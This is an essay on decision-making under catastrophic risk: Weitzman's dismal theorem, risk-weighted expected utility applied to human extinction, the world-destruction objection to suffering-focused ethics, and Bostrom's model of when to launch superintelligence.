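Someone who follows this rule prefers the safer vaccine and will give something up to make a small risk smaller. She still needs to decide what to do when the rule excludes every option, as it does for the doctor with two dangerous drugs. She also has to know whether a gamble's risk is above or below her limit. If experts tell her that the chance of hell is one in a billion, the chance that they are wrong could raise it to about one in a million, which is her limit.

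## Extreme climate change: when the expected loss has no finite value

A collider disaster could at worst destroy the Earth, which puts some limit on the loss. With climate change it is harder to say what the worst case is, or how unlikely it is. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that under some fairly standard assumptions the expected loss is infinite, so we can't use expected value to decide how much to spend on avoiding that loss.

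### Two curves that agree until it gets hot

Climate sensitivity is the average warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought it was probably between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Nobody has observed a world 8°C warmer than ours, so there is little evidence about how likely very high sensitivities are.

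Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a Pareto distribution to the same starting figures: a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The normal distribution has a thin tail because its probabilities shrink faster than exponentially as the temperature rises, while the Pareto distribution has a fat tail because its probabilities shrink only as a power of the temperature.

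| Climate sensitivity of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

At 10°C, the fat tail gives a probability 20,000 times as high. Warming on that scale would probably take centuries. Weitzman cites a study that estimates that with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would sometimes kill a person after about six hours.

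### How the expected loss becomes infinite

Weitzman measures how well off people are by their consumption, *C*, after subtracting climate damage. Consumption today is 1. He converts it into utility with a formula that economists often use:

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

*η* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The formula keeps it constant, so people feel the same about risking a tenth of their consumption whether rich or poor. If *η* is 2, utility is −1/*C*. Halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 then lowers utility by 1, while halving it from 1/100 to 1/200 lowers utility by 100. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

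Weitzman then asks how much consumption we should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The poorer the future, the more that unit is worth. If *y* is the natural logarithm of future consumption, the answer is

*β* ∫ e^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

Here *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *y*, and *β* is the discount factor. The integral is a weighted sum over every possible future. When consumption collapses, *y* is a large negative number, so e^(−*ηy*) is very large.

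If *y* follows a bell curve whose spread we know, the probabilities shrink faster than e^(−*ηy*) grows, so the integral is finite. But the spread depends on things like climate sensitivity, which we have to estimate from a limited number of observations. When we average over the possible spreads, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only as a power of *y*.

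An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite. More observations make the tail shrink faster, but no finite number makes the integral finite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem, and it also holds if the original distribution isn't a bell curve. If *η* is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite for the same reason.

A made-up example with *η* = 2 shows how the growth in losses compares with the fall in probabilities. Each disaster leaves a tenth as much consumption as the one before.

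| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance with a thin tail | Adds to expected loss | Chance with a fat tail | Adds to expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 160 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 810 | 1.2 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1 in 10^16 | almost nothing | 1 in 2,560 | 3.9 |
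| 1/1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1 in 10^36 | almost nothing | 1 in 12,960 | 77 |

The expected loss stays at about 0.91 with the thin tail, however many more rows we add. With the fat tail, later rows add more and more, so the total grows without limit.

### Refusing without a lexical view

Every disaster in the table has a finite loss, and none takes absolute priority over the others. The expected loss is infinite only because the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, as in a St Petersburg gamble with losses instead of winnings.

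The same thing can happen in the utopia gamble if we don't know how bad the hell would be. Suppose *H* has a fat enough tail that its expected value is infinite. Multiplying it by *p* still gives infinity, even if *p* is a billionth. Someone who follows expected value would refuse the gamble at every chance above zero, although she would accept a small enough chance of any hell whose badness was known and finite. She would also have no reason to prefer a smaller chance of the unknown hell to a larger one, just as when we set *H* to infinity.

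### Choosing the worst case

The obvious way to make the expected loss finite is to assume a limit on how bad things can get. In the example, if we leave out every disaster worse than a fall to 1/100, the expected loss with the fat tail is about 1.5. It rises to 6.7 with a cutoff of 1/10,000 and to about 100 with a cutoff of 1/1,000,000. With the thin tail, it is 0.91 in all three cases, so the choice of cutoff hardly matters.

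Weitzman sets his own limit by comparing humanity's survival with an individual's. Economists calculate the "value of a statistical life" from how much money people want in return for a small extra risk of death. Weitzman puts this value very roughly at 100 times a person's yearly consumption. The corresponding value for civilisation is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. In his model, the value for civilisation determines how low consumption can fall before society "dies".

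Suppose the chance of such a death is 0.5% and *η* is 2. Weitzman calculates the middle row below, and the same formula gives the other two rows.

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | 98% |

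The risk is the same in every row. A modeller who picks the first row would recommend a large but conceivable effort, and one who picks the last would recommend giving up nearly everything.

### Nordhaus's two conditions

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, thinks the theorem applies to few real problems. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that it holds only if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tail is fat enough that losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

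Nordhaus finds the first condition unrealistic. Weitzman's utility function implies that we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

For the second condition, he looked at how often economies have collapsed. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods. Larger falls were rarer, and their frequency dropped quite quickly with size. If we extend this pattern, each further tenfold fall in consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than the one before. The expected loss is then finite unless *η* is at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

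This evidence is useful for wars and failed governments, but less so for climate change. A collapsing country can import food, and its people can leave. The worst climate scenarios would affect every country at once, and there are no past cases to count.

Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Over the last 400,000 years, carbon dioxide and temperature have risen and fallen together. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so an estimate based on this relationship should overstate how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore puts the upper limit at about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. If he is right, the distribution of temperatures has no infinite tail.

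In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers that a ceiling on temperature wouldn't put a useful ceiling on the damage. He also says that critics focus too much on the infinity. Nobody would pay an infinite amount, and a modeller can easily change the model to give a finite answer. But that answer will depend on the change the modeller chose, as it does in the table above.

I think Weitzman's argument is more convincing than Nordhaus's, although his point is more modest than the claim that the expected loss is infinite. He agrees that most of the extreme outcomes will probably never happen and that economists should keep calculating costs and benefits. He wants them to try several assumptions about the worst cases and to admit it when the results disagree. Nordhaus accepts that the tails sometimes matter enormously. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application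 to Climate Change* (2011), he concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### What an infinite price would buy

Even if one extra unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable, we don't have to give up everything for the future. Someone with no food would pay almost anything for the first loaf of bread, but not for the hundredth. If we could put 1% of today's consumption in a perfectly safe store, future consumption could never fall below that level, and the expected loss would be finite.

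Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics of this objection but doubts that such a store exists. Cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely without guaranteeing anything. He therefore works out when the expected loss is finite under a given policy. Suppose that consumption falls as 1/*T*^*γ* at high temperatures *T*, and that the probability density of *T* falls as 1/*T*^*g*. The expected loss is finite only if

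*g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1)

In Nordhaus's model *γ* is 2, and one theoretical estimate of climate sensitivity has a tail with *g* = 2. The expected loss is then finite only if *η* is below 1.5. Weitzman has suggested damages that rise much more steeply, with *γ* at about 6.7, which lowers the limit on *η* to 1.15. Since he considers 2 a plausible value for *η*, the expected loss can still be infinite when policy is taken into account.

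### Looking for fat tails in climate models

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for an infinite expected loss in three larger models that the US government has used. They ran each model 100,000 times with different assumptions and recorded the harm from emitting a little more carbon dioxide. The average of any finite number of runs is finite, so they instead estimated how quickly larger harms become less likely. They summarised this rate with a tail index, which is below 1 when the true average is infinite.

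Two of the models, DICE and PAGE, had thin tails. In the third, FUND, the discount rate determined whether the expected harm was finite. When future welfare was discounted by 0.1% a year, the tail index was below 1, so the expected harm had no finite value. At 3% a year, the index rose above 1 and the expected harm was finite. Weitzman had argued that uncertainty about catastrophes could matter more than the discount rate.

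The models also differ in ways that have little to do with the climate. DICE reduces consumption by a percentage, which always leaves some, while FUND subtracts damages that can reduce it to zero. PAGE also subtracts damages, but its modellers put upper and lower limits on the uncertain inputs. A thin tail in PAGE may therefore be due more to those limits than to the actual risk.

Anthoff and Tol also collected 2,786 published estimates of the harm from carbon dioxide. The tail index was slightly above 1, but they couldn't rule out an infinite average.

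### Maximin and precaution

If expected value gives no answer, we might use a rule that doesn't need it. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin, we would refuse the utopia gamble however small the chance of hell, as long as the safe world is really safe.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. He imagined a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should take the dull job, however safe flying is.

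The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous but defended it only for special situations. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a precautionary principle for problems like climate change. Under these conditions, maximin applies when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition because we know roughly how often planes crash. The utopia gamble also fails it if we know *p*, and it fails the second condition for most people because they would care about the difference between 10 and 1,000.

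Maximin has a further problem with climate change, because every policy might end in catastrophe. Weitzman cites estimates that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a century, and 40% after a thousand years. If the worst case is the same whether or not we cut emissions, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

A catastrophic precautionary principle does better here. Its strict form is the two-number rule, which recommends cutting emissions if that makes a catastrophe less likely, even if the cuts reduce the risk only a tiny amount and keep many people poor. Applying the principle also means counting the dangers of remedies such as nuclear power and deliberate cooling of the planet, which might have fat tails too.

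Weitzman calls his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but he worries that taking it literally would stop all progress. He suggests asking how much we know about each danger. Astronomers have good data on large asteroids, so we can be fairly certain that the probability of an impact is small. We know much less about extreme warming, and he thinks that should make us more cautious. People who ignore small chances often do the opposite, treating a risk as zero partly because the estimate is so speculative.

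### Whose fear counts, and who is still alive

If the answer depends on how bad the worst case is, we could ask people how bad they think it is and combine their answers. Millner shows that the combined ranking may put no limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, even if every individual does. The ranking can depend almost entirely on the most risk-averse people, however few they are, so a handful of people who would refuse almost any gamble on utopia could decide for everyone.

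Millner also points out that Weitzman's model leaves out deaths. In the model, consumption per person falls towards zero while the population stays the same, although people would starve long before consumption got that low. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level. People who never exist add nothing to the total, so catastrophes that shrink the population count for less.

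That helps if the worst outcome is an empty planet, but not if it is a hell, because the victims of a hell are alive and there could be any number of them.

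## Preventing human extinction when one is averse to risk

People in Weitzman's model are cautious because each extra unit of consumption adds less to their well-being than the one before. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can be cautious even if every unit adds equally to their well-being. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies her theory to human survival and reaches an alarming conclusion.

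Pettigrew introduces the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species, whether it is her first or her two-hundredth. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 49. He thinks Sheila can still rationally choose the first, because it rules out a day with no new birds.

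### Buchak's formula

Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement on it. If the utilities of the outcomes, from worst to best, are *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, the option is worth

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

*P*₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *u*₂, *P*₃ the probability of one at least as good as *u*₃, and so on. The function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 for an impossibility to 1 for a certainty. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², a 50% chance of doing better counts as 25%, so the riskier reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila and she goes to the other one.

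In the utopia gamble the worst outcome is −*H*, and utopia improves on it by 1,000 + *H* with probability 1 − *p*. With *r*(*q*) = *q*² the gamble is worth

−*H* + (1 − *p*)² × (1,000 + *H*)

When *p* is small, this roughly doubles the weight on hell, so the break-even *H* halves. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. That means *r*(½) = 1/6, which *r*(*q*) = *q*^2.585 satisfies.

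| Chance of hell | Break-even *H*, expected value | With *r*(*q*) = *q*² | Near Buchak's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 98,000 | about 48,700 | about 37,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,899,000 | about 4.9 million | about 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | about 990 million | about 495 million | about 383 million |

So ordinary risk aversion lowers the chance of hell that someone will accept, but she still takes the gamble once that chance is small enough. To refuse however small the chance, she would need a weighting that jumps at certainty. Suppose *r*(*q*) is 0.9 × *q* when *q* is less than 1, and 1 when *q* is 1. Even a tiny chance of hell then lowers the gamble's value to just under 900 − 0.1 × *H*, which is less than 10 whenever *H* is greater than 8,900.

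Pettigrew's statement of the theory rules out such jumps because it requires *r* to be continuous. A jump would also express only the certainty effect, which stops mattering once no option is sure to avoid hell. The factor of 0.9 would then apply to both options, and she would again compare them by expected value.

### Four futures and two charities

Longtermists think that some of our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future go well. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

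He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life. Both extreme futures contain 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, and he assumes the greatest misery is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The last column shows how much each future counts if *r*(*q*) = *q*^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
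| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities grow or shrink in proportion. In expectation, a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation removes about a billion.

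The risk-averse calculation gives the opposite result. The miserable future contributes about −1.5 trillion, the happy one about 316 billion, and the mediocre one about 99 billion. The total is roughly −1.1 trillion, so making survival more likely makes things worse. The Happy Future Fund lowers the score by about 9 million, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

A donor doesn't have to be unusually risk-averse for the ranking to flip. With *r*(*q*) = *q*^1.5, she would prefer 36 new species for certain to a 50% chance of 100, and 72 for certain to an 80% chance of 100. On Pettigrew's figures, the ranking flips at an exponent of about 1.41.

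Mild caution has a larger effect here than in the utopia gamble, where it only halved the break-even point, because utopia was almost certain there, while the long happy future has only a 1-in-100,000 chance. Buchak's formula greatly reduces the weight of an unlikely best outcome, in this case by a factor of about 300, but raises the weight of the miserable future by only half.

A reader who is more hopeful about humanity therefore gets a different answer. If we keep the miserable future 100 times less likely than the long happy one, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at the same level of caution once the chance of the happy future is above about 1 in 10,000. It is also the better choice if we keep Pettigrew's other figures but lower the chance of the miserable future from 1 in 10 million to below about 1 in 24 million. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely.

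Pettigrew also finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. It can fail if a happy future contains goods, such as great art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in a miserable one. Tripling the value of the happy future is enough to reverse the ranking at an exponent of 1.5, but at 1.6 even multiplying it by eight isn't enough.

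### From cautious donors to everyone

So far the argument applies only to people who are risk averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about eight climbers on a rope. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section or go down. All eight agree about the odds, how good reaching the summit would be, and how bad an injury would be, but their attitudes to risk differ, so five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

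Buchak had already proposed that when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she argues that climate policy should therefore give extra weight to the worse possible consequences, while still giving some weight to the better ones. She offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that takes account of what precaution costs.

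Pettigrew finds her principle too strict. It would forbid taking a risk on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that he would object. It would also let a very cautious minority veto nuclear power. His own proposal, which applies only when someone might be harmed, is to average the risk attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, so the average might be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

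Pettigrew presents this as a challenge and doesn't recommend the donation. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' theory of value or with judging actions only by their consequences. He writes of the overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes the argument will make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

### Regret and diminishing value

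Perhaps Sheila is maximising expected utility after all, and Pettigrew has left regret out of the calculation. If she sees no birds at the riskier reserve, she will regret not having gone to the other one. If that regret were as bad as missing three species, the riskier reserve's expected utility would fall to 48.5. The safe reserve would then have the higher expected utility, so we would need no new theory to explain her choice.

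If regret explains why people are cautious, Pettigrew's argument loses much of its support. A donor's regret is trivial next to 10^19 years of happiness or misery, and she will have died long before anyone knows how the future turned out. Her caution about birds would then give her no reason for the kind of caution about humanity that the argument requires.

Another suggestion is that Sheila doesn't value 100 species about twice as much as 49. Such diminishing value explains a lot of ordinary caution, but it can't explain Allais's tickets, because the popular choices violate independence whatever each sum of money is worth. Buchak's theory allows both choices even if every dollar is worth the same, for instance with *r*(*q*) = *q*^1.3. The sure $2,400 then has a value of 2,400, compared with about 2,393 for the first gamble. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, the option with the $2,500 prize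 has a value of about 592, compared with about 590 for the alternative.

Diminishing value wouldn't support the Happy Future Fund anyway. If extra happy lives add less and less value while extra miserable ones count in full, the long happy future might be less than a hundredth as good as the long miserable one is bad. Given Pettigrew's probabilities, expected value would then favour the Quiet End Foundation too.

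### Whose attitude to risk should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their legal proxies or elected representatives. They think a simpler explanation of the climbing case is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

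They then consider whether people's attitudes to risk show what is in their interests. Suppose that Ann and Bob both have the preferences in Allais's example, and we must choose between two policies:

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy | Ann: small benefit; Bob: large benefit | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing |
| Second policy | Ann: large benefit; Bob: small benefit | Ann: nothing; Bob: small benefit | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing |

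Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob prefers it because he will probably get nothing either way, and he would rather have a chance of the large benefit. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits, only to different people, so an impartial policy-maker should think them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests, which removes one reason for deferring to those attitudes.

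Mogensen uses a similar case against Pettigrew in particular. If we owe it to people to respect their attitudes to risk, we should surely choose the policy both people prefer. Pettigrew's method applies an averaged attitude to the *total* benefit, which is the same under both policies, so it permits either one.

Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we have to justify our attitude to risk to the people affected, more than the decision itself. Utilitarians value total welfare, but this doesn't settle which probabilities or which *r* to use, so we may take these from the people we are choosing for. They can still all prefer a different option, because each considers her own welfare while we consider the total.

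Mogensen answers that a duty to defer to people on this one point must come from respect for them, because it doesn't follow from the aim of producing good outcomes. He adds that anyone moved by respect would find it strange to ignore what Ann and Bob both want. This seems right, and it weakens Pettigrew's extension of his argument to everyone, since he was addressing people who care only about outcomes. It doesn't affect his simpler argument about donors who are cautious themselves.

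It is also unclear why cautious people should get extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think treating all reasonable attitudes equally would be less arbitrary. Buchak (2026) closely connects taking risks for another person with distributing benefits and burdens between people. That connection might provide a reason for the extra weight, because many people already think the worse off should have some priority.

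Deferring to people's attitudes to risk is harder still when those people don't exist yet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that you can have a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child in ten years, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one adventurous, so whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have had the other.

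Mogensen adds that someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate how good a gamble is for her. We could avoid this problem by considering only the people who will exist whatever happens, but that would leave out almost everyone in the long-run future.

### Whether extinction is the best way to avoid misery

Even a very cautious donor could do better than either charity. Any given reduction in the chance of a long miserable future is better if it makes a good future more likely instead of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming, which would also help people and animals alive today.

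They add that a peaceful end to humanity isn't a realistic option. A voluntary one would need everybody to stop having children, and forcible attempts would cause suffering and probably leave survivors in a worse world. Pettigrew partly anticipates the point about better alternatives. He finds that if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is, a small improvement is enough to make the Happy Future Fund the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. More cautious donors need a much larger improvement before they switch.

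Surprisingly, Buchak's theory can recommend that a cautious person take an irreversible step now rather than delay it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe our planet and another inhabited one. There is a 30% chance that both civilisations become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, each worth 100. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², this gamble is worth −2 for each planet, so we would rather have neither civilisation. We can end ours now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting us end both.

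| | Other planet a dystopia | Other planet empty | Other planet a utopia | Risk-weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End ours now | 30% | 0% | 70% | −2 |
| Wait, then end both if we can | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting scores worse, even though it gives us a chance to prevent a gamble that we think is bad. It halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, but it cuts utopia's weight by three-quarters and dystopia's by less than half. Someone whose first aim was to minimise expected torture would still wait, because waiting reduces the chance of a dystopia from 30% to 15%. People who are averse to risk and people who are averse to suffering can therefore reach opposite conclusions about extinction.

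### The world-destruction objection

People who give extreme suffering absolute priority face the more direct charge that they ought to welcome a painless end of the world. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces this charge to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that some evils cannot be compensated for. R. N. Smart made it famous in 1958 as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Smart argued that negative utilitarians would have to approve of someone painlessly killing everyone.

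The charge applies only partly to lexical views, as the two-number rule shows. An empty world scores (0, 0) and the safe world in the utopia gamble scores (0, 10), so someone with a lexical view would prefer the safe world to emptiness. They would also keep a paradise with occasional headaches, which a strict negative utilitarian would end. But any future with some chance of torture has a negative first number, and the actual future certainly contains torture, so someone following the rule would choose emptiness if it were really available.

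Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarians have a similar problem. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace us with slightly happier beings, traditional utilitarianism would require it, even if we already lived in a paradise without suffering. He concludes that the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, even the critic Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections apply to both. But this doesn't make either implication acceptable, and someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong in itself can reject both theories.

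### Answers that depend on the circumstances

Several replies accept that an empty world would be better and deny that anyone should try to bring it about.

- **Cooperation.** Most people want humanity to survive. Knutsson argues that anyone with unusual values has strong tactical reasons to compromise, because she needs other people's help with her most important goals. A group that threatened everyone else would lose any chance of working with them to prevent torture.
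- **Irreversibility.** If only humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering, and nobody would be left to help them. Sentient life could also evolve again, or another civilisation could spread through space and cause more suffering than we would. Then again, humans might spread suffering through space themselves. While we are this uncertain, there is value in surviving to learn more.
- **Practical impossibility.** An attempt to end all sentient life would almost certainly fail, and a failed attempt could cause enormous suffering.

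These are good reasons, and together they make a lexical view far less dangerous than its critics suggest. But each depends on the claim that the attempt would probably lead to more extreme suffering or do less to prevent it. None of them would count against pressing a button that ended all sentient life everywhere, instantly and permanently.

Another suggestion is that we should train ourselves never to consider killing people, because those who do usually make things worse. Knutsson thinks this also fails as a reply in principle, because it concerns which habits lead to the best results, and the theory would still call killing right in the rare case where it was best.

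Moral uncertainty gives a different kind of protection. Someone who is 60% confident in a lexical view might hesitate to destroy everything that matters on the other views she takes seriously. This would stop her from pressing even a perfect button, but the lexical view would still imply that she should press it. The protection also depends on how she handles her uncertainty. If she adds up what is at stake on each theory, the one that gives torture absolute priority may outweigh the rest, and if she follows the theory she finds most likely, she presses the button.

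### Answers that meet the charge in principle

A defender can instead change the theory to say that torture takes priority when we judge how good an outcome is, but that nobody may kill people who haven't consented, whatever the outcome. She would then refuse to press the button for a reason that didn't depend on the circumstances. Her view would no longer be purely about consequences, so she would need to explain how the ban on killing applies to risky actions, as absolutists must in the case of the skier. She would also still have to think it good news if a natural event painlessly ended all life.

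To avoid that as well, she has to change her view of what is bad. If premature death or the frustration of people's deepest wishes can be as grave as torture, instantly ending eight billion lives involves some of the gravest harms. But a world that continues long enough will contain more of these harms than its sudden end would, so extinction may still minimise the total. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

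Knutsson accepts the implication but argues that it is less terrible than it sounds, because most sentient beings are not humans with good lives. He cites two experts who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave caged laying hens −8, and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −7. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal.

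The comparison with the vet is weak, because the button would also kill billions of people who want to go on living and whose lives contain no torture. But the reply does answer the charge in principle. It leaves the lexical view intact, and critics would have to explain why the happiness of those who would live on justifies the agony of those who would be tortured.

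## Launching superintelligence when the danger is death

Pettigrew's donor chooses between preventing extinction and hastening it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cause extinction as a side effect, but it might also let everyone live much longer. Some people want to ban it, and suggest that accepting even a 1-in-10 chance of killing everybody would be wildly irresponsible.

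Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that everybody is already dying without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, and most people alive now have only a few decades left. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it he probably has only months to live, and if it succeeds he gains many years. He might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though he could die while waiting. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the critics' frequent one, Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

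Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he considers only people alive today. He explores what follows from this view without arguing that it is correct, and says that the best timing all things considered would depend on other factors too.

### Forty years against 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would lead to treatments that reverse ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of them die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

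(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* has to be below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. With a much smaller medical gain, from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

For the Trinity test, Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million, about 300,000 times lower. Much of the difference comes from counting the deaths that result from not going ahead as well as those that result from going ahead, since nobody thought that cancelling the test would deprive every person on Earth of a thousand years of life. The rest comes from leaving out everyone who might live later.

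Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader used this to restate the model as a deal in which we kill 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In the model, this deal has the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet most people would find the deal monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal, because the survivors could have children.

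Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it would be misleading to say it does. It shows only that life expectancy goes up. It leaves out how the extra years are distributed and the possibility that an extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. This is a fair defence of the simple model, but launching at substantial risks is also the better choice under his more elaborate models, and the reader's restatement applies to them too.

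### When waiting makes the launch safer

We don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. Safety research could reduce the danger if we waited, although people would keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the risk from a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, and he derives the launch date that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy. His formula amounts to a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

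(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, we should launch when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths during that year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
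| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
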